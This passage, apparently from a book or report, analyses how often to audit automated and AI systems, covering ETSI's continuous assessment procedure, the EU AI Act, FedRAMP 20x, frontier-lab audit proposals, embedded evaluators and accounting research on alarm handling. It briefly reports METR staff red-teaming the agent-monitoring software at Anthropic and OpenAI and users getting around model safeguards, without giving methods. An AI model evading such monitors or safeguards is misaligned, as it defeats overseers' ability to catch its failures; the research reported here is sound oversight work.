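An auditor who has examined a system and its in-line checks still has to decide when to examine them again. One option is to turn the assessment into software that the organisation can run every week and after any event that might have made the last result out of date, such as a new release.

If the payment company audited weekly instead of quarterly, the expected wait for the next audit would fall from 45 days to 3.5. Also auditing after each release could catch a fault in new code almost at once, but audits triggered only by releases would have missed the date fault, which came from a supplier.

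### The ETSI procedure

In January 2026 the European standards organisation ETSI published a procedure of this kind for AI systems. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) has six steps:

1. The organisation collects the requirements that apply to the system, from laws and standards to contracts and its own policies. If two conflict, the law comes first, then harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU commissions to spell out a law), then industry practice and internal policy.
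2. The organisation turns these requirements into measurements. For each aspect of quality, such as accuracy or privacy, it lists the risks. For each risk it writes at least one requirement, with a metric, a threshold, a method of measurement and a frequency. All of this goes into a file that both people and software can read.
3. Software collects evidence, such as logs, settings and samples of the system's output, and calculates the metrics.
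4. The software compares each metric with its threshold and records any deviation as a finding.
5. The software updates the system's conformity status and issues a report that links each finding to the evidence.
6. Staff correct what went wrong, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

The last four steps repeat with every cycle. Interested parties, such as customers and regulators, review the file before the first cycle and again only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.

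An assessment cycle can start after a planned event, such as a scheduled date or an update, or an unplanned one, such as drift, falling performance or a security anomaly. A new model always starts a cycle. Detecting unplanned events depends on the statistical tests described earlier, so it is subject to the same delays and false alarms. A company that rents its model may also not notice when the provider changes it.

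### An example: drift in demand forecasting

ETSI illustrates the procedure with an invented company, ACME Retail Analytics, whose model predicts an online shop's sales for the coming week. If shoppers change their habits, the forecasts get worse, and the shop orders too much of some products and too little of others.

ACME uses two articles of the EU AI Act, one on risk management and one on accuracy and robustness, to derive a requirement to detect and address significant drift. Every day and after every deployment, software compares the latest data with the model's training data using the population stability index (PSI), with a threshold of 0.20. ACME keeps the results for a year.

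In the first week of August 2025, the PSI reaches 0.27. The August 7 report changes the system's status to "non-conformant (temporary)" and gives ACME until August 15 to retrain the model on recent data and adjust how it scales the inputs. L, the repair time in the earlier formula, can therefore be up to eight days. The shop can keep receiving forecasts in the meantime, because the change in status doesn't require anyone to switch the system off.

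The report's stated reason is that the PSI exceeded its threshold on three consecutive days, but the file from step 2 contains no three-day rule, so the shop can't tell whether one bad day would have been enough. The PSI is also a questionable choice of metric. The shop learns its actual sales within a week or so, so ACME could have measured the forecasts' error instead of how much the inputs had changed.

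In ETSI's other example, an assistant summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. The requirement is that its answers and logs contain no readable personal data, but the threshold allows such data in up to 0.5% of them, on the grounds that detection tools raise false alarms and a limit of zero is often impractical. The measured rate is 0.3%, so the assistant passes. With the same threshold, the payment company could make 8,640 wrong decisions a day and still conform, and it would pass every assessment despite its date fault.

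### Who decides and who judges

ETSI sets the steps but leaves most of their content to the organisation, which chooses the metrics, thresholds and frequencies. The organisation must justify each pass-or-fail threshold by the system's purpose and risks, but the procedure sets no minimum. The organisation may also accept a risk instead of reducing it, and an accepted risk is then left out of the assessment. A source of requirements qualifies only if someone can derive metrics from it, which is easier for a spending limit than for a duty to treat applicants fairly.

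Whether anyone challenges these choices depends on who fills the roles. The "auditee", usually the provider, sets the scope, writes the file and runs the measuring software. The "auditing party" judges the results, and a third role is to attest the outcome to others. ETSI offers three paths:

| Path | Who judges the results | Who attests the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider | The provider |
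| Third-party assessment | An independent outside body | Usually that body |
| Certification | An accredited certification body | That body, by issuing a certificate |

Self-assessment is therefore a form of continuous monitoring. ETSI asks the auditing party on every path to be independent and objective, but a provider can hardly be independent of itself. On the other two paths, the outside body may have to verify or formally accept the scope and metrics before relying on them. This protection is important because the provider still supplies the evidence.

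ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which the certification body's software may renew or revoke automatically after reading the provider's evidence through a secure interface. The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for the logic of the decision. Automation could cut the time between a failed test and revocation to minutes, but the certificate stays valid if the provider's software logs the wrong data.

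One assessment can also query another. If the payment company rents a model, its software could query the provider's system every day to check whether the model still conforms. This might reveal a change that the provider never announced, but only if the provider offers an interface for these queries and the results are accurate.

### The AI Act's monitoring duty

ETSI's procedure is voluntary, and ETSI disclaims any warranty that the specification conforms to any law. The EU AI Act does not mandate continuous assessment, but ETSI describes it as one way to meet the Act's intent and expects that future harmonised standards will probably require it. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard listed by the EU is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, but conforming to ETSI's specification creates no such presumption.

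Article 72, on post-market monitoring, is the part of the Act closest to the procedure. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use it to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must follow a written plan and be proportionate to the risks. Article 72 sets no interval and does not require an independent auditor.

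The duty covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it applies from the same postponed dates as the Act's logging duties, which are December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 43 of the Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count. A provider could therefore include certain kinds of updates in its original plan and never need a new assessment for them. If one of those updates made the system worse, post-market monitoring would have to detect it.

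ETSI's procedure could supply much of what Article 72 requires, including regular measurements, a record of the results and a link from each result to a requirement. The self-assessment path might be enough, since the article doesn't require an outside assessor. But a provider that followed the procedure could still fall short. Some of the Act's requirements, such as effective human oversight, are hard to reduce to a threshold. The provider can also drop a risk from the assessment by accepting it, but this doesn't remove a legal requirement. And deployers often hold the data, so the provider needs agreements to collect it.

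### FedRAMP 20x: automated checks of cloud security

The US government is trying a similar approach with real suppliers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. Under its older route, providers describe their security controls in long documents, and assessors examine the controls every year. The newer route, FedRAMP 20x, calls instead for automated evidence from the running service.

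The evidence must support a list of Key Security Indicators, which FedRAMP (2025) has mapped to the controls in the older federal catalogue. Knox Systems, a vendor in this market, counts 56 indicators for low-impact services and 61 for moderate-impact ones. An unofficial page, *FedRAMP 20x Moderate Pilot active*, lists themes that include service configuration, identity and access, logging, and change management. Secureframe, which took part in the pilot, gives the example of automatically enforcing the intended state of a service's resources. Software would, for instance, close a private storage folder that an employee had accidentally opened to the public.

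For the second phase, FedRAMP (2025) added "persistent validation" of the indicators and kept a process for giving notice of significant changes, so the design combines repeated validation with notices triggered by events. "Persistent" does not by itself set the interval that determines the delay.

Phase 1 of FedRAMP 20x ran from April to September 2025 and covered low-impact services. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, providers made 26 complete submissions, but FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 because it had not expected so many. Providers had automated much of their evidence, but people still had to review it. Services that passed received a 12-month authorisation, as FedRAMP had announced, so the expiry date kept the yearly interval.

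Phase 2 tested moderate-impact services from November 18, 2025, to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions and issued the first authorisations on March 6. Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Accelerates Continuous Validation* reports that six more followed by April 27 and that the pilots are over. According to Knox Systems, the new rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027, after an optional period that began on July 4, 2026.

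These numbers show that providers can produce such evidence and that the government will accept it. They don't show whether the automated checks find more security faults than yearly assessments did, or find them sooner. Security settings are also easier to test than decisions. Software can check immediately whether a folder is public, but the payment company may wait 30 days to learn whether a refusal was right.

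### How often to audit an AI developer

Companies that develop the most capable AI models are harder to put on a schedule, because a model, its safeguards and the management behind them change at different speeds. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a separate frequency for each:

| What auditors examine | When they examine it |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, incident response and general security | Once or twice a year |
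| Training runs, new releases and incidents | After each event |
| The deployed model's behaviour, its settings and how people use it | Continuously, with automated monitoring |

Under this proposal, a certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors reviewed the change. Brundage and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an organisation must seek to amend its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

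The word "materially" is difficult to apply. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new certification, such as how large a change in a model's capabilities must be. A trigger that compares each version only with the one before it can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose the payment company reassesses its software whenever an update raises the error rate by more than a tenth. Twenty updates that each raise it by a twentieth would trigger no reassessment, but together they would multiply the error rate by 1.05^20, or about 2.7. The company should therefore compare each new version with the last one that was fully assessed.

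Brundage and colleagues estimate the costs of four levels of assurance, with "very high uncertainty". At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them, for about $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, they spend several months gathering direct evidence and verify that the model they examine is the one in use, for $1 million or more. The two highest levels need continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year, but neither is feasible yet. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which carry out such assessments and could gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

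*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a pace of one major model release about every 110 days. At that pace, a developer that bought the cheapest audit for each model would spend roughly $1 million to $2 million a year. Time may be a greater obstacle than money, since an audit at the second level could last until the next model is ready.

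Gomez and colleagues study auditors who work for the developer but report to its board. They find that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because users discover new ways around its safeguards. It is also the most expensive to renew, because it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. Assurance about governance lasts longest and costs least, but it can be misleading. Before its 2017 breach, the American credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures, but attackers got in through known weaknesses it had not fixed.

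The paper treats a yearly audit as the baseline for most areas. It reserves quarterly audits for the highest risks or the aftermath of serious incidents, because each audit takes staff away from engineering and safety work to give interviews, find documents and track repairs. For unexpected events, it recommends a rapid review that takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. Even this review could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days. Continuous auditing would be faster, but the developer would have to pay for it up front, hire specialists, protect the sensitive data it collects, and supervise the auditing software.

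Both papers base their schedules on standards and on practice in other industries, but don't test them on a developer to see what assessments at different frequencies would have caught.

### Yearly audits in Illinois and evaluators inside the companies

Illinois law requires yearly independent audits of AI developers from 2028. If a developer releases a major model every 110 days, it will release about three between audits. A yearly audit could still give useful findings about governance, for which both papers consider that interval suitable, but its findings about a particular model may describe one the developer has already replaced.

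Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a different arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, an article based on CNBC interviews, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge in September 2026 and that Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed it. An embedded evaluator can start asking questions on the day of an incident instead of waiting for an audit date. But the scheme is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

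Anthropic has so far gone further, announcing on October 15 that six researchers from METR, one of the groups that analysed the Hugging Face attack, now have roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) gives the terms. The researchers can use company laptops, office space and internal tools, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may then state publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

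METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Some others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A third group receives more information than the narrow reviewers but less than METR, and can publish freely.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some areas unreviewed. Because they can review only a small sample, they will probably miss rare problems unless someone points them out.

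The evaluators' independence is also in question. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

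OpenAI had not announced its evaluators by the time of the CNBC interviews in October, but it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and promised details within weeks. It had also just dismissed three employees. OpenAI says they broke rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The dispute matters for the new scheme because embedded evaluators will learn much less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

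Anthropic's risk reports show what a half-yearly schedule can miss. The second report, published on August 14, 2026, covered February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal site rud.is, the report disclosed that a classifier, an automatic filter, had an eleven-month gap, which led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks. A gap that long must have opened by September 2025, so the first report, in February, missed it. A weekly test that sent known dangerous requests through the filter might have found the gap within days, depending on what caused it.

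Outside reviews of these reports also take time. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of the February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR's reviews of two sections of the August report followed on October 20 and November 5, 67 and 83 days after the report was published. In the meantime, METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The October review came five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so it is too early to tell whether embedded evaluators will shorten the delay.

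METR has also tested the software that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results at OpenAI, after a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had worked there for three weeks.

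## What studies of continuous auditing have found

Most research on continuous auditing concerns company accounts, and little of it measures whether faults are found sooner. Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi (2018), in the introduction to their collection *Continuous Auditing*, expect it to improve the quality of audits and financial reports but concede that this was "never empirically studied yet". All three support continuous auditing, and Vasarhelyi led the trial at Bell Laboratories, so they had good reason to cite any such study they knew of. Researchers have built trial systems, tested software on old records, observed how people react to continuous auditing, and asked companies whether they use it.

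### The Siemens pilot

Siemens, the German engineering group, ran much of its business on SAP, a set of programs for tasks such as purchasing and accounting. *Continuous IT System Auditing* (Walker, 2015), a master's thesis that draws on published accounts of the Siemens project, reports that one audit of a site's SAP system took almost 70 person-days. At that rate Siemens could audit each site only once every two years, too seldom to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law on financial reporting and the controls behind it. In 2005 the company asked its auditors to find a solution that did not require more staff.

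The auditors first estimated that software could perform 25% of the steps in an audit. After working through the steps in detail, they raised the figure to 68%. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls*, the researchers' own account of the pilot, concludes that people grossly underestimate how much of an audit can be "formalized", or written precisely enough for a program to follow. A program can check whether passwords expire after 90 days, but it can't judge whether a manager's explanation for an exception is convincing.

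If every step took the same time, the remaining 32% would take people about 22 of the 70 person-days, and the same team could visit each site roughly every eight months. A fault that only a person could find would then go undetected for about four months on average, down from a year, and one that software could find would go undetected for half a day if the software ran daily. But the steps that need judgement probably take longer. If they took 60% of the hours, the team could return only about every 14 months.

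Siemens had already approved the existing audit programme, so following it closely saved time and money. But it was written for people, and a single instruction could mix work for software with work for a person. Given an instruction such as "Review who can release payments and follow up anything unusual", software can list the names and compare them with the list of approved staff, but a person has to decide what else counts as unusual. The team therefore had to redesign parts of the audit to separate the two kinds of work.

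The other difficulty was what the researchers call alarm floods. If an administrator switches off password expiry for a system with 5,000 users, software that checks each account will raise 5,000 alarms about one mistake. The Siemens team arranged alarms in a hierarchy so that the software could report such a mistake once, at the system level. They also sent each alarm to a person chosen by role. A later paper, *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, warns that floods of false alarms can incapacitate an internal audit department. It cites two proposed remedies, both combining evidence from several tests before anyone has to look at an exception.

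The 68% figure is the share of steps that software could perform, so it measures potential labour savings. It doesn't show whether the software found faults that the auditors would have missed, or how much sooner it found others. It also comes from an audit of computer controls, which are largely settings that a program can read.

Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi (2018), in *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice*, later drew lessons from pilots at two major firms. They describe continuous auditing as a rare case in which researchers led a significant change in auditing practice. The researchers who reported on the pilots had also helped to run them, which weakens the evidence. Chan and colleagues add that AT&T, IBM, MetLife and several other large companies were exploring continuous auditing, but only in single processes such as paying suppliers.

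### Tests on old company records

Auditors who run a new test on real records usually don't know how many errors the records contain, so they can't tell what share the test has caught. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors of known size in a company's old records. They then measure what share of the planted errors the test finds (the detection rate) and count how many correct records it flags.

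The software needs a benchmark to compare the records with. Suppose it forecasts the value of the goods a company receives each day from the orders placed a week earlier. The forecast errors have a standard deviation of 3%, and the software raises an alarm when the recorded value differs from the forecast by more than 6%. If the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the software will raise a false alarm on about 17 days a year. If a researcher plants an error by adding 10% to one day's receipts, the software has about a 91% chance of detecting it, but the chance falls to about 16% if the researcher adds 3%. A published detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the planted errors.

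A better forecasting model reduces the ordinary forecast errors. If their standard deviation falls to 2%, the company can lower the alarm limit to 4% without causing more false alarms, and the chance of catching the 3% error rises to 31%.

Kogan, Alles, Vasarhelyi and Wu (2014) simulated a continuous auditing system with purchasing records from a major health care provider. One layer checked the records against fixed business rules, and a second compared them with statistical forecasts. The simulation also included investigating and correcting anomalies within a day or so, before the software made its next forecasts, which a yearly auditor can't do.

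An uncorrected error in the records distorts later forecasts. Suppose the software uses the average of the past ten days as its forecast, and a clerk enters one day's receipts at twice their true value. For the next ten days, the forecast is about 10% too high. Most correct entries will set off false alarms because they fall well below the forecast, and a new error that overstates receipts by 10% will match the forecast and pass. The auditor can prevent both problems by correcting the first entry on the day it sets off an alarm.

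Kogan and colleagues concluded that auditing all the data continuously could give better results, but only if auditors changed their practices to take advantage of it. Correcting an entry also requires knowing its true value, which staff can find for a delivery by counting the goods. If they change an entry that was already right, they make later forecasts worse.

In *Design and implementation of continuous monitoring and auditing in SAP*, Singh and Best (2019) ran another simulation on a large sample of accounts payable transactions, which record what a company owes its suppliers. Their system turns business rules into adjustable tests and compares each transaction with the expected result. Replaying old records shows that the tests can run on realistic data, but not whether staff would have dealt with the alarms or whether anyone would have behaved differently knowing that software was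 monitoring the transactions.

### How managers and auditors react

An experiment that seemed to answer part of that question no longer counts as evidence, because The Accounting Review retracted the article in 2015. In *Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring*, Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler (2008) reported that they had randomly assigned 72 experienced corporate managers to periodic or continuous monitoring, and to short-term or long-term incentives. They claimed that more frequent monitoring reduced one form of profit manipulation but could also harm managers' decisions, depending on the incentives.

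Library databases still carry the abstract, marked as retracted, but a reader who meets the claim in an older work may not know that the article was withdrawn. The retraction doesn't prove that continuous monitoring has no harmful effects. Managers who know that software flags every unusual expense might well turn down a worthwhile project because it would look odd, but this experiment can't be used to show that they do.

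*The effect of continuous auditing and role duality on the incidence and likelihood of reporting management opportunism* examined what happens when internal auditors have a dual role, providing assurance on managers' work and also advising them. It distinguished two ways managers can raise a company's reported profits. In accruals manipulation, they change an accounting estimate, for instance by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. In real manipulation, they change how the business operates, for instance by postponing maintenance until next year.

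When auditors had identified real manipulation, they were more likely to report it if the company used continuous auditing or if it separated the two roles. For accruals manipulation, neither made a significant difference to reporting. Any benefit of continuous auditing may therefore depend on the kind of misconduct. These results concern how likely auditors are to report manipulation, not how much of it occurs.

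The Wisconsin School of Business, summarizing what appears to be the same research, suggests that continuous auditing can help auditors make better decisions but may raise concerns about their objectivity. One likely reason is that auditors who set up and run a monitoring tool may become reluctant to find fault with it. At the payment company, for example, an auditor who chose the alarm limits might later have to judge whether they were too high.

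### How many companies use it

Four surveys in 2006, 2010 and 2011 asked companies whether they had continuous auditing. The most detailed, reported in *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Monitoring Technology Implementation* (Gonzalez, Sharma and Galletta, 2012), went to members of the IMA, an association of management accountants, in May 2011. In the other three, large accounting firms surveyed their clients.

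| Survey | Fully working | Partly in place | Planned | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2006 | 13% | 37% | 31% | 19% |
| KPMG, 2010 | 7% | 13% | 3% | 77% |
| Grant Thornton, 2011 | 33% (both combined) | | 67% (both combined) | |
| Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011 | 21% | 22% | 16% | 40% |

Half of the firms that responded to the PwC survey used some form of continuous auditing, as Alles and colleagues note, but nearly three quarters of those firms had systems that were not yet fully developed. If all the firms with plans in 2006 had carried them out, 81% of respondents would have had at least a partial system. No later survey in the table comes near that figure.

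The surveys reached different groups of companies, so the fall from 50% to 20% between PwC's survey and KPMG's doesn't prove that anyone gave up continuous auditing. Gonzalez and colleagues concluded that adoption had grown little, if at all, and that most users were still experimenting. A serious weakness of their own survey is its response rate of 2.33%, or 210 usable answers from 9,013 people e-mailed. If people whose companies had such a system were more inclined to answer, the true share of users was lower than the survey found.

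In the same survey, about 13% of companies with continuous auditing carried it out in real time and 12% daily, but 29% did so monthly and 32% quarterly. For companies that did so quarterly, the expected wait for the next check is 45 days, the same as for a quarterly audit, so a company can report that it has "continuous auditing" without having reduced its detection delay. Monthly or quarterly auditing was more common among companies whose system was fully in place (64%) than among those still building one (53%).

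The checks were not always independent, either. Internal audit owned the system at 77% of the companies but performed the work at only 58%. Elsewhere, the work was mostly done by risk managers or by the IT department, whose checks on its own systems are monitoring rather than auditing.

Among respondents whose companies had not adopted a system, 76% said that they had not looked into it yet, 17% cited a lack of funds, and 8% doubted that it would bring much benefit (they could give more than one reason). Gonzalez and colleagues also analysed which factors were associated with an intention to adopt the technology. Companies that planned continuous monitoring were convinced that it would help them meet their goals, but the same was not true of companies that planned continuous auditing. Across all the answers about auditing, an expectation that the system would make work easier and pressure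 from other people inside or outside the company predicted the intention to adopt it.

Five years later, Compact (2016), a Dutch magazine for IT auditors and advisers, called it "ironic and disappointing" that the hoped-for benefits of continuous monitoring had still not come true. It attributed the reluctance to invest mainly to the difficulty of quantifying costs and returns, because a company can see what the system costs but can barely see the failures it prevents. The payment company would face the same problem, since the errors prevented by a daily check would not show up in any invoice or loss.

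### Fewer reported weaknesses, smaller rises in fees

*Examining the Potential Benefits of Internal Control Monitoring Technology* used company records, rather than opinions, to study firms that had installed software to monitor their controls in response to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those firms were less likely to have a material weakness, a gap in controls serious enough that a large error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Their audit fees and the time taken to complete their yearly audits also rose less after the law took effect.

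This is some of the better evidence that the technology helps, but it shows only an association. The firms chose to buy the software, and a well-run firm with money to spare might have had fewer weaknesses and lower fees without it. Fees also still rose, though by less. Walker cites interviews in which managers said the technology had shortened their audits. These also suggest that it helps, but the managers had already invested in it.

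The number of reported weaknesses is an ambiguous measure. Better monitoring should find more problems, at least at first. Under the American rules, management reports on its controls as they stand at the end of the year, so a weakness that staff find in March and repair by June does not count. Fewer reported weaknesses could mean that the software allowed firms to repair them in time, or that the firms that bought it already had good controls.

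The technology in this study was also a management tool, so the results are better evidence about the value of a company's continuous monitoring than about the value of an independent auditor who works continuously.

### Frameworks for auditing AI

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the AI auditing methods then available could be used continuously. They defined continuous auditing of AI as an electronic support system that automatically checks an AI system against relevant norms and standards in real time or near real time. They found general calls to monitor algorithms but no established body of research on continuous auditing of AI.

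They searched for publications that presented a tool or framework for auditing AI. These ranged from software libraries such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, which calculates measures of bias, to guidance from Britain's data protection regulator on how organisations should examine their systems. The researchers derived six criteria from earlier definitions of continuous auditing and gave each publication one point for every criterion it met. Publications most often met the criteria of collecting data, working automatically and judging against standards fixed in advance. Few of the frameworks were directly suitable for continuous use, and many covered only one sector or one kind of problem.

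The review assessed designs on paper, so a tool could score well without ever having found a fault in a running system. It also gave its six criteria equal weight, although a tool that meets five but can't run repeatedly is of little use for continuous auditing. Many of the publications date from 2018 to 2020, before companies began to use large language models widely, so the review describes the field in 2022 and not the tools that companies can buy now. Minkkinen and colleagues also expected continuous auditing of AI to suit internal auditors best, because it needs constant access to the system. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic are an early attempt to give outsiders such access.

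None of the studies above compared what a continuous auditor and a periodic auditor found when both examined the same automated decisions. FedRAMP's pilots and the reviews of Medicare's payment screening did not make this comparison either.

The payment company could run such a comparison by planting 40 faults of different sizes in a copy of last year's records and giving the copy to two teams that don't know where the faults are. One team would receive the records a quarter at a time and the other a day at a time, and both would work the same total number of hours. The company could then compare how many faults each team found, how many wrong decisions the software had made before each fault was found, and how much time each team spent on false alarms. Equal hours are important because otherwise a team that audits more often might do better only because it worked longer.

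### From invoices to people

Accounting records are well suited to testing continuous auditing because someone else usually holds a second record of the same fact, such as a supplier's record of what it delivered or a bank's record of what it paid. An auditor who doubts an entry can resolve the doubt by comparing the two records, often within minutes. This does not work for entries that are estimates, such as the number of customers who will fail to pay in the following year, and managers and auditors can disagree about those.

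Many decisions about people are more like the estimate than the invoice. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and the payment company has the same problem with the payments it blocks. The payment company can check its decisions by releasing a few blocked payments at random, but an employer can hardly hire rejected candidates at random to check its own.

Expert reviewers can't always make up for the lack of a second record. Suppose a system makes 0.1% of its decisions wrongly, and an auditor asks experts to review 3,000 of them. If the experts recognise every wrong decision but also object to 5% of the right ones, they will report about 153 errors, of which three are real. The estimated error rate would be about fifty times the true rate. If the decisions were about invoices, the auditor could clear the other 150 by checking the second record, but experts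 may continue to disagree about hiring decisions.

Correcting errors as they arise, the main statistical advantage in the simulations, is therefore harder with decisions about people. If an employer retrains its hiring software on reviewers' mistaken corrections, it builds those mistakes into later decisions. The 68% figure from Siemens probably doesn't carry over either, since a program that can check a password setting can't judge whether a refusal was fair.

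The methods for collecting evidence and managing alarms do carry over, as do the tests for those parts of a decision that have a definite answer. Software can check every day whether an agency sent its notice to the right address, whether the applicant had the full time to reply, and whether the file contains a reason. In Michigan, such a test could have flagged every fraud finding that lacked a staff member's assessment of intent, without anyone having to know which claimants had cheated.

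An auditor can also look for inconsistency when the right answer is unknown. Facchini sent language models the same start-up pitch under different founders' names. Nobody knows how much money the pitch deserved, but if the name should not matter, the amounts should be the same on average. A company could run such pairs through its system every day and use the betting test to decide when the difference is too large to be due to chance. This would detect unequal treatment of the pairs, but would miss a system that treated everyone equally badly.

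## What limits audit inside operational systems

Software can test every decision within milliseconds, but people have to deal with the alarms. The payment company's in-line check flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the good ones. It raises 18,818 alarms a day, of which 1,555 (8.3%) are for wrong decisions.

The earlier estimate of 78 reviewers allowed two minutes per alarm, which is enough to compare two dates. A reviewer who has to open the supplier's file, look at past payments and write down a reason might need ten minutes. Reviewing every alarm would then take 3,136 hours a day, or 392 eight-hour shifts. Because the company runs seven days a week, it would have to employ about 550 reviewers working five days each.

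Most alarms are false because errors are rare. Good decisions outnumber wrong ones by 999 to 1, so a check that flags 1% of good decisions and 90% of wrong ones raises 11 false alarms for every real one. If it flagged only 0.1% of good decisions, it would raise 3,281 alarms a day, which 68 people could review.

The reviewers check about 12 alarms to find each real error, which takes about two hours and costs about $80 at $40 an hour. Hiring them is worthwhile if each error would lose the company $500, but not if it would lose $50.

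*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of scaling human review to keep up with rapid rollouts as one barrier to monitoring. The report was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and draws on three workshops held in 2025 and 87 papers. It is a good guide to what practitioners find hard, but it doesn't measure how common or costly the problems are.

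*Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion article from Insurance Thought Leadership, describes an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week after it adopts AI. The insurer then cuts the share that people review from 10% to 5%. The number of reviews still rises from 100 to 250, and a larger random sample gives a better estimate of the error rate, although the article treats the cut as weaker oversight. But the number of unreviewed decisions also grows, from 900 to 4,750, and any errors among them stay uncorrected.

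### Ranking, grouping and automated triage

Suppose the company has only 40 reviewers, who can handle 1,920 alarms a day, about a tenth of the total. If they pick alarms at random, they find about 159 real errors.

A ranking lets reviewers start with the alarms most likely to be real. If half the real errors fall in the top tenth, the same 40 people find nearly 780 a day. But just as many remain among the 16,900 alarms that nobody opens, and the company has to decide whether to pay or refuse those by default. If engineers train the ranking only on alarms that people have reviewed, it can't pick up a new type of theft among the payments it ranks low, and this failure can go unnoticed. The company can guard against this by reserving some reviews for low-ranked alarms chosen at random. In 120 such reviews a day, people would normally find five or six real errors, and a lasting rise in that number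 would show that the ranking was getting worse.

Reviewers can group alarms that seem to have the same cause, as the Siemens team did with password settings. All 1,555 real alarms here come from one date fault, so a reviewer who recognised the pattern could settle most of them together. But a group may also contain alarms with a different cause. If a reviewer checks 30 random alarms from a group of 500 and finds them all harmless, the rule of three implies that up to about 10% of the payments could still be bad. Releasing the rest could therefore let through dozens of thefts.

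In automated triage, a second program closes the alarms that look harmless. If it closes 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones, about 3,200 a day remain for people to review. That takes 67 reviewers, and nearly half of the alarms they see are real. But the program closes 78 real alarms a day, only one in 200 of all the alarms it closes. To be 95% sure of finding at least one real alarm, an auditor would need to review a random sample of about 600 closed alarms, which would take 100 hours.

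### Alarms that people ignore

Knight Capital's staff generally didn't read the 97 e-mails that mentioned the faulty router. Researchers have measured responses to automated warnings most thoroughly in medicine, where software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

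Doctors can have good reasons to override medication alerts, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they are careless. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied more than 150,000 alerts. Doctors overrode about 53% of them, and the researchers considered about half of the overrides they examined appropriate.

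A reviewer at the payment company who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 92% of the time, so the share of correct answers is a poor measure of a reviewer's work. An auditor can learn more by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per refusal

The dispute over the American health insurer Cigna is about what counts as human review. Cigna uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses for which it considers that procedure necessary. Cigna pays automatically if the codes match and otherwise sends the claim to one of its doctors.

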